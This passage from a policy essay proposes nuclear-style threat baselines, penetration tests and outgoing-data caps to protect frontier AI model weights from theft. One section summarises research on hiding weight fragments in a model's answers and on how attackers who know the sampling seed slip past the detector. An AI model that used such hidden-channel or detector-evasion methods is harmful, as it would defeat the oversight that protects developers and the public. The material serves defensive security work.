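#### Dummy weights

The testers shouldn't copy the real weights, because the test would then create another copy to protect. The developer could instead provide a dummy, either an old, harmless model or a file of the same size that doesn't work. The regulator would have to check that the dummy has the same protection as the real weights, since a developer could otherwise put it in an unusually secure room. The testers could also try to alter the dummy without anyone noticing, to test whether the developer meets its duty to prevent tampering.

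#### Scoring

A thief succeeds if he finishes copying a model's weights before the security team stops him. With outgoing data limited to one megabit per second, copying a terabyte of weights takes about 93 days. If the security team notices the copying on day 20 and needs two days to cut the connection, the thief gets less than a quarter of the model. With a limit ten times higher, he would have finished in just over nine days.

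The testers would have at most six weeks to copy the dummy from a researcher's account, which is not enough time to finish at the lower speed. They should keep copying until someone stops them or the test ends. If nobody has noticed after six weeks, the regulator should count the test as a loss, because there is no reason to expect an alarm in the seven more weeks the thief would need.

A single cyber test would be as weak a piece of evidence as a single nuclear exercise, but small cyber tests are much cheaper to repeat. Once a week, at an unpredictable time, a tester could try to copy a small marked file out of the protected network. Stopping 59 attempts in a row would take just over a year and would give 95 percent confidence that the defenses stop at least 95 percent of such thefts. The attempts would have to differ, because a thousand attempts by an AI agent using the same method would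 be closer to one test than to a thousand.

#### After the test

The regulator should set a deadline for repairs and then have testers try both the old route and a new one. If the weakness is serious, the regulator could require the developer to move its most dangerous models elsewhere in the meantime.

The public should learn which attacker the test represented, when it took place and whether the defense held, but not how the testers got in. The NRC's annual report shows that this is possible, since it has given the number of times the defense failed without revealing how the mock attackers succeeded. Congress receives a classified version with more detail. A short delay before publication would give the developer time to fix any weaknesses.

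### Objections to government tests

#### Testers can't copy a state's secret tools

An intelligence agency may have tools like those of a foreign service, but it will hesitate to use them in a test because the developer's security team could record and study them, and so might a foreign spy in the network. The testers will therefore usually be weaker than the attacker they represent.

Letting the testers bypass chosen defenses solves only part of this problem, so a successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. If 12 people with ordinary tools can take the dummy weights, a foreign state almost certainly can too, but stopping those 12 people doesn't show that the developer could stop a state.

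#### A test could do damage

Banks accept some risk when they allow simulated attacks on live systems, and an AI developer would have to do the same. A careless tester could interrupt a training run or expose customers' data. The director should therefore forbid certain actions in advance, such as deleting files or opening customers' conversations, and the testers should record everything they do so that the developer can remove whatever they leave behind.

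Testing a separate copy of the network would be safer but would miss many ordinary mistakes, such as an old account that someone forgot to close. A copy makes sense for the most dangerous steps, like tampering with the hardware that isolates the weights, but the rest of the test should take place on the real network.

#### The government would learn the weaknesses

The most serious objection is that an agency might find a way into a developer's network and keep it secret for its own spying. A list of weaknesses at several developers would also be a valuable target for foreign spies.

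The law should require the testers to report every weakness to the developer within days and forbid the government from using what they learn for any other purpose. The developer could keep the detailed records on its own premises, where the regulator could read but not copy them. These rules would help, but an outsider could not easily confirm that an intelligence agency had followed them.

A government could avoid some of the problem by using private testers, as banks do. They would be skilled enough to imitate a criminal group at the OC3 level, and the regulator could choose and rotate them so that they did not depend on the developer for future work. Government specialists would then be needed only for tests at OC4 and above, where private testers are least likely to match the attacker.

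A foreign developer would have more reason to refuse such tests. A French company, for example, might accept a test by a French agency but not by an American one, even if it sold its models in the United States. The American regulator would then have to rely on the French result, which is reasonable only if the two governments simulate similar attackers and share enough detail to compare their methods.

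## Specified adversaries outside nuclear power

Governments have also described attackers for nuclear weapons sites, federal offices, chemical plants, defense contractors and computer products. An AI regulator could borrow from any of these descriptions. Some cover threats that the American rules for power reactors handle badly, such as espionage by foreign states.

### Nuclear weapons sites

The US Department of Energy's classified design basis threat covers the sites where the department keeps nuclear weapons or the material for them. It describes the possible size and abilities of terrorist forces. The government owns and defends these sites, so nobody has to decide where a private company's duty ends.

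Even such an owner can be slow to react to a new threat. The September 11 attacks made the existing document obsolete, but the department did not replace it until May 2003, almost two years later, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security*. Its sites then had until the end of fiscal year 2006 to comply, and GAO thought some probably could not. In June 2004 GAO warned that several problems could also delay the office in charge of the department's energy and science sites.

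The government gave its own sites almost two years longer than it gave private reactor operators, which had until October 2004 to meet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's April 2003 revision. The Energy Department may have had more to do, since according to POGO its sites had to prepare for about twice as many attackers as private fuel plants. But a department has to find the money in its own budget, whereas a regulator can order a company to pay for changes.

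The Defense Department also guards nuclear weapons, under separate policies. GAO later compared the two departments' security rules, threat assessments and funding. Responsibility for AI security could be split in the same way, because Nevo's plan for government-owned data centers involves the Defense, Commerce and Energy Departments. One of them should write the baseline for all the data centers, and someone outside all three should check whether the data centers meet it.

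### Britain's nuclear sites

In the United Kingdom, companies run the civilian nuclear sites and the government issues the design basis threat. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains the system in its *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (2022). ONR expects operators to design, evaluate and test their defenses against the design basis threat, which draws on assessments by the government's terrorism analysts. The government reviews the threat document every year and revises it every three years. ONR approves each operator's security plan under regulations from 2003.

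Until 2017 the British rules mostly prescribed security measures. ONR (2022) describes the new principles as a "pivotal shift" toward setting outcomes and letting operators decide how to achieve them. In its principles, ONR says the shift was possible because operators had become much better at managing security since 2003. The American proposal of June 2026 would make a similar change.

AI developers have had no such period of regulation. A required outcome is hard to enforce if a company cannot yet analyze its own weaknesses well and inspectors have little experience judging its analysis. An AI regulator should probably start with some fixed requirements and remove them as both sides learn.

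Three years is a long time between revisions, so ONR expects operators to collect and analyze threat information themselves, in proportion to the danger at their sites. The same practice would suit AI developers. ONR also wants emergency plans to cover severe attacks beyond the design basis threat, including prolonged attacks, and to specify how outside agencies would help. A similar duty would require an AI developer to plan for an OC5 theft even if it could not prevent one.

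Private companies can use the British threat document before they build anything. UK HPR1000, the project to bring a Chinese reactor design to Britain, used it as the assumed threat for a general security design that a future operator could adapt to its site. The project's public security report, UK HPR1000 (2020), lists a separate cyber design basis threat. The companies that design AI chips and data centers need the same early access, because they make decisions that a developer can't easily reverse. The government would have to decide which foreign companies could get that access.

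ONR publishes its principles without the annexes that link categories of material to levels of protection. In July 2022 it hired an outside firm, Templar Executives, to review the principles and how they were working, and ONR (2023) announced that the review was complete.

### Federal buildings

The Interagency Security Committee, a group of US federal agencies, sets security standards for buildings where federal employees do nonmilitary work. These include leased offices, according to *Interagency Security Committee Policies, Standards, Best Practices, Guidance Documents, and White Papers*, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

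The committee's *Design-Basis Threat Report* covers 33 "undesirable events" in nine categories and profiles the people who might cause them, according to CISA's *Risk Management Process 2021 Edition Summary* (2022). The events range from an attack with an aircraft to workplace violence. For each event, the report gives a scenario, a baseline threat, an assessment of how attractive the target is, and an outlook, according to WBDG, an online guide to building design.

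A list of events makes it harder to overlook a kind of harm. An AI developer's list could include stolen weights, poisoned training data, falsified test results, and threats against an employee's family. The drawback is that each event gets its own scenario, while a capable attacker may combine several. For example, a thief might start a fire to empty the building.

The agencies in a building set its security level based on five factors: its size, its population, its symbolic value, the importance of the work done there, and the threat to its occupants. They then select protective measures that match the risk as closely as possible without exceeding it. In a shared building, a committee makes these decisions. It consists of the tenants, the security organization, and the department that owns or leases the building. If there is only one tenant, that tenant's representative makes them.

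This is reasonable for federal offices, because the people who choose the level work in the building and would suffer in an attack. An AI developer would bear only part of the harm from a stolen model, so a regulator should set its level. The instruction not to exceed the risk would also suit AI developers poorly, because nobody can measure the risk from a new model precisely and a margin for error is worth paying for.

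The dates in CISA's *Additional Interagency Security Committee Resources* show that the committee replaced four editions of its threat report between September 2014 and October 2019, about one every 15 months. The report is an appendix to the main standard, so the committee can update the threats without rewriting the rest of the standard.

Only people with an official need can read the threat report. That causes little trouble when the government is the tenant, but private AI developers could not design their defenses around a document they were not allowed to read.

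The Interagency Security Committee's standard, *The Risk Management Process for Federal Facilities* (2024), limits agencies' use of its default level of protection. Some agencies may have been adopting the default instead of assessing their own buildings. CISA's *ISC Annual Review 2023* (2024) reports that the committee has a compliance subcommittee and that an executive order strengthened its authority.

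### Chemical plants

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required private companies to protect their chemical plants according to the risk at each one. A company with more than a set amount of certain explosive or toxic chemicals had to report them to the Department of Homeland Security. The department could then require the company to assess the plant's weaknesses, and it used that assessment to assign the plant to one of four risk tiers. The company also had to submit a security plan for approval. In July 2023 the program covered about 3,200 plants, according to the American Coatings Association's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Update*.

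This sequence would work well for AI. A developer would report a large training run and assess its own security, since it knows its systems best. The regulator would then assign a tier, so the developer could not choose a low one to save money, and the developer would write a plan to match. The strictest system that Mitch and colleagues propose has much the same steps.

The weak point of CFATS was that its legal authority was temporary. Congress authorized the program for four years in December 2014, according to the archived history in *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, then extended it by 15 months, by about three months, and finally until July 27, 2023. The Senate did not act in time, and the program expired. About 3,300 high-risk plants no longer had to follow its rules, according to the notice reprinted in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023).

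CISA, which ran the program, could no longer inspect plants or make them carry out their security plans, according to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Laws and Regulations*. The agency could only offer voluntary help and encourage plants to keep their protections. A month later, its director, Jen Easterly, said that every day without the program created "greater and greater risk," according to Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023).

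Companies also no longer had to report their chemicals, so the government's knowledge of which companies held which chemicals began to go out of date. Outdated knowledge would be a worse problem in AI, where a new developer could train a dangerous model within months.

There is a good argument for putting an expiry date in an AI security law, because the technology changes quickly and a deadline forces legislators to review the law. But if they miss the deadline, the existing duties should continue until they agree on new ones. The US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards lapsed on July 28, 2023, because Congress had not renewed them, even though terrorists were no less dangerous than before.

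### Defense contractors

The attackers in the public descriptions of these programs are mostly terrorists. NIST instead wrote its publication SP 800-172 to counter the "advanced persistent threat", which it describes as highly skilled teams, employed by nations, that keep trying over a long period and adapt when defenders resist. The countries usually meant are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, a law firm's article.

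SP 800-172 is a public NIST document containing security requirements for companies and other organizations that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The requirements apply when the information belongs to a critical program or a particularly valuable asset. NIST intends them to keep the information secret, unaltered and available.

SP 800-172 does not bind a company until a federal agency puts it into a contract. Each agency chooses the requirements that suit its needs, and NIST doesn't expect agencies to use all of them. The Pentagon uses the requirements in its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) for contractors. The certification's highest level relies mainly on SP 800-172, according to *What Is NIST 800-172 and Advanced Security Structures*, an article by Continuum GRC, which sells compliance services. NIST also publishes a companion guide for assessing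 whether an organization meets the requirements.

The best feature of SP 800-172 for AI is that it openly names states as attackers, which makes clear that developers are responsible for defending against foreign intelligence services. But it sets no limits on the attacker's people, money or time, so a "persistent" state attacker could be at the OC4 or the OC5 level. An assessor can confirm that a contractor has adopted the chosen requirements, but that does not establish which level of attacker those requirements would stop.

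The publication also protects the government's information but not the company's own. An AI developer that sells a model to the Pentagon might have to protect the military's files at this level while keeping the model's weights on a less secure system. A contract could close this gap by requiring the developer to protect the weights too, but that would not affect developers without defense contracts.

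NIST published the original edition of *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* in February 2021 and replaced it in May 2026 with a revision by Pillitteri and Ross (2026).

### Scoring an attack

The Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating the security of computer products, uses points to describe attackers. An evaluator looks for ways to break the product and scores the effort each one takes, called its attack potential. The evaluation manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), sets the scores.

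Suppose an AI developer encrypts its weights and stores the key in a security chip, and an evaluator finds a way to extract the key. The table shows this hypothetical attack's scores, using the manual's official values.

| Factor | Official range | This attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for a day or less, 19 for more than six months | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 8 for experts in several fields | One expert | 6 |
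| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 11 for closely guarded secrets | Documents the maker shares under a confidentiality agreement | 3 |
| Access to the product | 0 for unlimited, 10 for difficult | Needed for less than a month | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 9 for several custom-made kinds | Specialized, but possible to buy | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **21** |

The manual sorts totals into five bands: Basic (0 to 9), Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more). The attack scores 21 points, so it requires an attacker with High potential. The chip's maker can therefore claim that it resists attackers with Moderate potential, but the chip fails if the maker claimed that it resists attackers with High potential.

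This method could help an AI regulator measure how much new models change the threat. If an AI model let a layman carry out the same attack in a week, the points for time would fall from 4 to 1 and the points for expertise from 6 to 0. The total would drop to 12, and the chip would no longer qualify for even a Moderate resistance rating. The points for access and equipment would stay the same, because a model can't supply the chip or the laboratory.

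The scale stops too low for AI, however. An attack that takes experts in several fields six months scores 25 points (8 + 17), even if they use only public information and standard equipment and have unlimited access. That is already Beyond High, the band that covers every total from 25 to the maximum of 57. A product can therefore pass the hardest test with a known weakness that a criminal group at the OC3 level might have the skill and time to exploit. The number of people doesn't affect the score either, so a state with 100 experts can score much the same as a gang with ten.

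The manual says its values are "not mathematically proven" and that evaluators may need to adjust them. Its example is a login code of at least four digits, all different, with obvious sequences such as 7654 forbidden. In the worst case, a four-digit code, there are 5,026 possibilities. An attacker who can make one guess a minute needs about 42 hours on average. The manual scores this at 1 point and calls it less than Basic, although its table puts every score from 0 to 9 in the Basic band.

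The scoring also focuses more on single weaknesses than on combinations. According to the manual, several weaknesses may together make a product easier to break than their separate scores suggest. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure devices, lists multi-part attacks among those the scoring doesn't really consider. It also points out that remote attacks matter much more than physical ones for connected devices. A theft of model weights would probably be remote and involve many steps.

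Evaluators are also expected to test a product only up to the level of attacker its security claims cover, according to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022). Whoever writes those claims, often the product's maker, chooses the level, though a buyer can demand a higher one.

The Common Criteria would therefore work better for the parts an AI developer buys than for the developer as a whole. A regulator could require that the chips isolating the weights resist attacks up to a certain score. The regulator would have to add higher bands and include the attackers' staff and AI models in the score, but there are precedents for adapting the system. For example, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adapts it for hardware devices.

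### Which features suit AI?

The table compares the baselines on four points that matter for AI developers.

| Baseline | Does it cover foreign states? | How often does it change? | Can private companies read it? | Does protection depend on the possible harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Public summaries mention only terrorists | Took almost two years after September 11 | Only with a clearance | Covers only weapons and weapons material |
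| British nuclear sites | Public text stresses terrorists and insiders | Yearly review, revision every three years | Yes, if they need it for their work | Yes |
| Federal buildings | Details restricted | About every 15 months from 2014 to 2019 | Generally not | Yes, through five factors |
| CFATS | Written for terrorism | Expired in 2023 | Companies assessed their own plants | Yes, through four tiers |
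| SP 800-172 | Yes | After five years | Yes | Only for critical programs and valuable assets |
| Common Criteria | Scores effort, whoever the attacker is | Main text revised in 2017 and 2022 | Yes | Only if the maker or buyer chooses a higher level |

NIST's description of the attacker is general enough to publish. The British government controls who reads its document, so it can be more specific. A public text with a restricted annex would combine these approaches. The public text should name foreign states, as NIST does, and the main suppliers should be able to read the annex, as they can read the British document.

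Tiers would suit AI too, but the regulator has to decide what should change between them. A higher tier could require more certainty of stopping the same attacker, or it could assume a stronger attacker. The second option makes more sense for theft, because states will save their few OC5 operations for the most valuable models. A developer with an ordinary model could prepare for OC3, and one with a model that automates research could prepare for OC5.

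A model's value to a thief can differ from its danger to the public. A model that designs better computer chips might attract a foreign intelligence service without helping anyone hurt people, while a small model trained on dangerous biology might mainly interest terrorists. The tier should therefore depend on who would want the model as well as the harm it could do.

None of the revision schedules is fast enough for AI, though the 15-month average for federal buildings comes closest. More frequent revisions would help only if developers could keep up with them. The Energy Department's sites struggled to keep up even when they had more than three years.

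## How guarding weights differs from guarding nuclear material

Faster revisions would not help much if the nuclear method did not suit model weights in the first place. The case for using it on AI developers is an argument from analogy:

1. Model weights, like nuclear material, stay in a known place that guards can surround.
2. Their owner will notice a theft and may be able to undo it.
3. Alarms, barriers and guards can interrupt a theft before the thief has finished.
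4. The weights stay dangerous and scarce, so they remain worth guarding.
5. Developers need a license, which gives the regulator something to attach a security duty to, and there is an agreed measure of the harm.
6. The nuclear method works because of these five features, so it should work for model weights too.

The five premises are roughly true of plutonium and the plants that hold it, but none is true of weights without qualification. Developers and governments could bring some of them closer to being true of weights.

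### Copies in many places

A fuel plant can lock its plutonium in one vault, but an AI developer that sells access to its model can hardly do the same with the weights. Every group of servers that answers customers needs a copy, and researchers and engineers need more copies for experiments and backups. All the copies are equally useful to a thief, who can choose the one with the weakest protection.

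In the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo did a calculation about employees that also applies to copies of the weights. If a chief executive is 98 percent sure that each of 50 people who can read the weights won't leak them, the chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent. Fifty data centers that each had a 2 percent chance of losing a copy would give the same result, if the chances were independent. With five data centers, the chance of losing nothing would be about 90 percent.

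Developers can respond by making fewer copies. At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights, and several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each new full copy. Everyone else would use software that runs the model without exposing its weights.

Confidential computing goes further by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip, so a thief who copied the file from a disk couldn't use it. The chip holds the key, runs only code that reviewers have approved, and releases only the model's answers.

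RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step. But in mid-2024 RAND did not consider it ready for everyday use, and the versions for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks on the chip. In 2026, experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues still ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important tasks in AI security, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. A developer can reduce the number of copies of its weights now, but it probably can't yet rely on the chip alone to protect the remaining ones.

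Under the nuclear method, the protected site would therefore have to include every place where someone could read the weights. The regulator would ask for a list of these places instead of approving a plan for one fenced area, and the developer would have to defend all of them against the same attacker.

### Noticing a theft

Nuclear operators measure their material and keep accounts of it. A plant that starts the month with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships 30 should have 90 left. If it finds only 89.8, it has to explain the missing 200 grams. Small differences are normal, because scales are imperfect and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. The operator looks for differences larger than these causes can explain.

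A patient thief can steal nuclear material in amounts small enough to pass as ordinary losses. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, who worked at a nuclear plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, took about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium this way over several months. The police found him by chance when they arrested some of his neighbors for another theft. Once they recovered the uranium, no thief could use it.

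Checking that the weights are all still there can't reveal a theft, because copying a file leaves the original intact. If the police find the file on a thief's computer, they can't be sure they have recovered every copy, because he may have already sent it to other people.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model that leaked in January 2024. Both companies had already given copies to selected outsiders, so these cases were closer to insider leaks than to break-ins.

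No government or leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed that outside attackers have stolen the weights of a leading closed model. At the end of September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on any attempts they knew of. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report on Khanna's letters, Alper writes that there are few known cases of stolen weights. Headlines about theft don't always make clear what the thief took. One in TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* mentions a White House accusation that China was "stealing from Anthropic," which could mean weights or something else.

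The lack of confirmed thefts would be reassuring for plutonium, because a large theft would eventually show up in the material accounts. It is much weaker evidence that no weights have been stolen, because someone could copy them without the developer ever finding out.

A developer can keep accounts of the data that leaves, even though inspecting the original weights won't reveal that they were copied. It knows roughly how much data it should send out in answers to customers, software updates and research results, so it can investigate any excess. At SL4, RAND wants developers to match every communication to a known kind of activity and to store the logs on hardware that prevents anyone from editing them. These accounts are a fair equivalent of a nuclear inventory and have the same weakness, because a thief can try to stay within the normal variation.

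### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A cap on outgoing data limits what such a thief can take. RAND suggests several caps. One, at SL4, would limit the data leaving through network connections each year to about 5 percent of the size of the weights, or 50 gigabytes for weights that fill one terabyte. Another, at SL5, would limit the data leaving an isolated network by any route, including disks and paper, to 50 gigabytes a month. A developer at SL5 would have to meet both caps.

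| What the thief needs | At 50 gigabytes a month | At 50 gigabytes a year |
|---|---|---|
| The full file (1,000 gigabytes) | 20 months | 20 years |
| A copy at a quarter of the precision (250 gigabytes) | 5 months | 5 years |
| A tenth of the file, as a safety margin (100 gigabytes) | 2 months | 2 years |

The last row matters most. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, because a thief might store the weights at lower precision or get dangerous abilities from only part of them. A theft that seems to need almost two years under a cap may therefore take two months.

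RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and almost no burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both views can be right, because research servers and customer-facing servers send out very different amounts of data. A yearly allowance of 50 gigabytes is roughly eight billion words, which is plenty for a research team. But a company that serves customers may send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, and even at 100 gigabytes a day it would use up the allowance in twelve hours.

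#### Checking the answers

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to protect servers that must send out a lot of data. Its threat model is an attacker who has taken over such a server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers.

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. A separate, trusted server that knows the seed can repeat the calculation and should get almost the same tokens. An attacker who hides data in the output has to change some tokens, which creates mismatches. Small differences in how chips round numbers also cause occasional mismatches, so the server can't treat every mismatch as an attack, and an attacker can still hide a little data.

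In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, the check reduced the hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of what the attacker could otherwise have sent. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from servers that send out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days with the check, instead of about one.

That is a large improvement, but applying RAND's safety margin reduces the 200 days to 20. The check also covers only data that leaves in the model's answers, and it would not stop a model that its developer had built to reveal its own weights.

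A later paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), describes a version that can run after every answer while keeping the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. This version quickly caught attackers who did not know the seed, but some who knew the seed escaped detection for 250 answers by sending only a few hundredths of a bit per token.

At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a terabyte would take an enormous amount of text, but a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, the length of a few long answers. An attacker who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt it. Limits on outgoing data must therefore be combined with hardware that always keeps the key inside the chip.

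#### Shorter answers

A developer could also shrink its legitimate traffic so that it could operate under a lower cap. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, had a model rewrite its answers concisely and then compressed the text, which cut it to about 3 percent of its original size. A service that sent 100 gigabytes a day would then send three, or about 1,100 gigabytes a year, which is still 22 times the yearly allowance in the example.

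Their most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model writes ten yes-or-no questions about a problem, a large model answers them, and the small model then revises its own answer. On the easier tests, the small model then solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that it had first failed but a larger model had solved. Much of the gain, however, came from the small model's extra thinking. On one set of school mathematics problems, it solved 23 percent of these problems with the large model's answers and 19 percent when it answered its own questions. Few customers would accept this method in place of the full model, so for now a widely used service can't have a cap as tight as a laboratory's.

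### Delay and response

Nuclear security engineers judge barriers by a timing rule. After an alarm, the attackers must still need more time to finish than the guards need to stop them:

delay remaining after detection > response time

Suppose thieves need one minute to get over a fence, two to open an outer door, four to open a vault, and three to take the material and escape. The guards need six minutes to respond. An alarm that sounds once the thieves are over the fence leaves the guards nine minutes, and one that sounds once the outer door is open leaves seven. One that sounds once the vault is open leaves three, which is too late however reliable the alarm is.

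The rule also shows which alarms to improve. If the fence alarm works 80 percent of the time and the door alarm 90 percent, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one gives the guards enough warning is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1, or 98 percent, though the guards must still win the fight. A better vault alarm would not raise that figure.

Under the rule, only time after detection counts as delay, so an intrusion into a network can last for months without giving the defenders any. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers put a hidden entrance into software updates that 18,000 organizations installed, then broke further into more than 200 of them. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the attackers had about 14 months of undetected access.

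For model weights, the limit on outgoing data gives the rule a useful new form. The thief fails if

leak rate × (time to notice + time to stop) < size of the smallest useful copy

Even organizations that know the danger can take a long time to notice a theft. In March 2026 thieves took an access key from METR, a group that tests AI models, and used about $600,000 worth of computing credits over three weeks, according to SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026). METR explained that it normally used the models heavily and had set no spending limit on that key. The thieves were able to use a model but did not get its weights. In May other attackers tried to reach frontier models through METR, which found no evidence that they had obtained any non-public data.

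The table applies the formula to one theft that lasts 23 days (three weeks to notice and two days to stop) and another that lasts as long as the SolarWinds intrusion. The smallest useful copy is 100 gigabytes.

| Time until the developer stops the thief | At 5 gigabytes a day | At 50 gigabytes a month | At 50 gigabytes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 days | 115 gigabytes lost, theft succeeds | 38 gigabytes lost, theft fails | 3 gigabytes lost, theft fails |
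| 14 months | 2,100 gigabytes, theft succeeds | 700 gigabytes, theft succeeds | 58 gigabytes, theft fails |

In the example from 2025, five gigabytes a day would still get past the checks on answers. Only the strictest cap would protect the weights during an intrusion as long as SolarWinds. A developer that can't accept such a cap has to notice thieves sooner. According to the formula, at five gigabytes a day, it has to notice and stop them within 20 days.

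Some thefts would be too fast for any human response. In their work on hidden data, Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is only 100 megabytes per server. The cap on outgoing data therefore has to be automatic and cover all the servers together.

Guards at a vault can see the people they are fighting, but a security team on a network may not know every account an intruder has stolen. Closing one account may only warn the intruder, who can keep using the others. The response time in the formula should therefore run until the team has closed every way to get the weights out, which may take much longer than disconnecting the first server it suspects.

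### Does the danger last?

The main isotope in weapons plutonium has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a thief could take ten years to collect enough for a bomb and the material would still be usable. If a thief took that long to collect the weights of a 2026 model, the model would probably be obsolete by the time the theft was complete.

Other developers catch up quickly. According to AISI's July 2026 figures, open models are only four to seven months behind closed ones at cyber tasks. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot concedes its open model Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but claims it gets better results than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. A developer may therefore doubt that it is worth spending billions to guard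 weights that will soon have a free equivalent.

According to Nevo, how long a stolen model stays valuable depends on what the thief wants. A country that steals a model to help its economy may lose the advantage when better models appear, though he thinks the theft could still put it years ahead of where it would have been otherwise. But if a model is good enough for a thief to do something terrible with, newer models don't make it less useful for that purpose.

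This reply is strong as long as every better model is closed and has working safeguards. It fails once anyone can download a model with the same dangerous ability, because the attacker no longer needs to steal anything. Guarding the closed model is then almost as pointless as guarding one whose weights are already public.

The regulator cannot tell from an average lag when that has happened, because a model can be months behind overall and ahead in one skill, as Moonshot claims for Kimi K3. The regulator should therefore compare particular dangerous abilities. If downloadable models can find software flaws as well as a closed model can, but cannot match its help with biological weapons, the closed model still needs its full protection.

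Weights are easier to guard than plutonium in one respect, because they can lose their value before a slow theft is finished. Suppose a free equivalent will appear six months after a model's release. A thief who starts on the day of release and needs five months will have the weights only one month before the equivalent appears, and one who needs 20 months gains nothing. If the developer retires the model and deletes every copy halfway through the theft, the thief will never get the rest. A cap on how fast data can leave therefore only has to hold until a free equivalent appears, although nobody knows in advance when that will be.

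For a model that speeds up AI research, even a short lead could be valuable. A thief who had it for one month might use that month to build its successor.

### Copying abilities without the weights

A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without breaking in, by asking the model many questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation. Nuclear security has no equivalent problem, because nobody can make plutonium from the electricity a power plant sells.

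OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, doing this, according to Alper. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI depends on abilities extracted from American models. Federal investigators found that developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the answers, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

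Copying a model by training on its answers is hard to treat as one more kind of theft in the design basis threat, because the answers are the product the developer sells. A cap of 50 gigabytes a year on outgoing data would stop a thief from taking a terabyte of weights quickly, but it would still let out eight billion words of answers, which could teach a competitor's model a great deal. Since customers receive their answers through the same channel, a lower cap would affect them first.

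Developers can still make distillation slower and more expensive. At SL3, RAND recommends limiting how fast each account can use a model and looking for suspicious patterns across accounts. Limiting each account does little against someone with thousands of false identities. Looking for patterns is more promising, but a competitor's questions may look much like those of an honest customer who uses the model heavily.

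A competitor that distills a model still needs computers and skilled staff to train its own, and it learns only from the answers it gets. If the original model refuses to discuss weapons, the competitor will learn little about them, whereas a thief with the weights can remove the refusals. Guarding the weights therefore still protects against the worst misuse, even if it can't preserve a commercial or national lead. The joint report makes separate recommendations for deterring illicit extraction, which is sensible because penalties and checks on customers work better against distillation than tighter security around the weights.

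### No license and no unit of harm

A company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a commercial reactor in the United States. The commission can therefore examine the security plan before any fuel is on the site, and it can suspend the license later if the plan fails. A developer needs no such federal license to train a model, so the weights of a dangerous model may already be in several data centers by the time a regulator learns of it.

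Registration, as in the strictest system that Mitch and colleagues describe, could partly serve the purpose of a license. Developers would have to register before training began to match the timing of a nuclear license. The EU instead controls access to its market, so it has power over companies that want to sell there but not over a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

A regulator could also place the duty on large data centers, which are hard to hide and take years to build. An owner might have to show that a site could withstand a specified attacker before renting it out for training the most capable models. This would reach developers before they started training, but would miss anyone who trained a model across many small sites or abroad.

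In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommend that governments start with broad legal principles, closely supervise how developers follow them, and add specific rules as they learn more. They argue that regulators don't yet know enough to write detailed rules but can judge whether a company's practices are adequate. A design basis threat fits this advice fairly well, because it specifies the attacker and leaves the developer to choose the defense. The regulator still needs enough skilled staff to judge that defense, and Schuett and colleagues consider building this capacity urgent.

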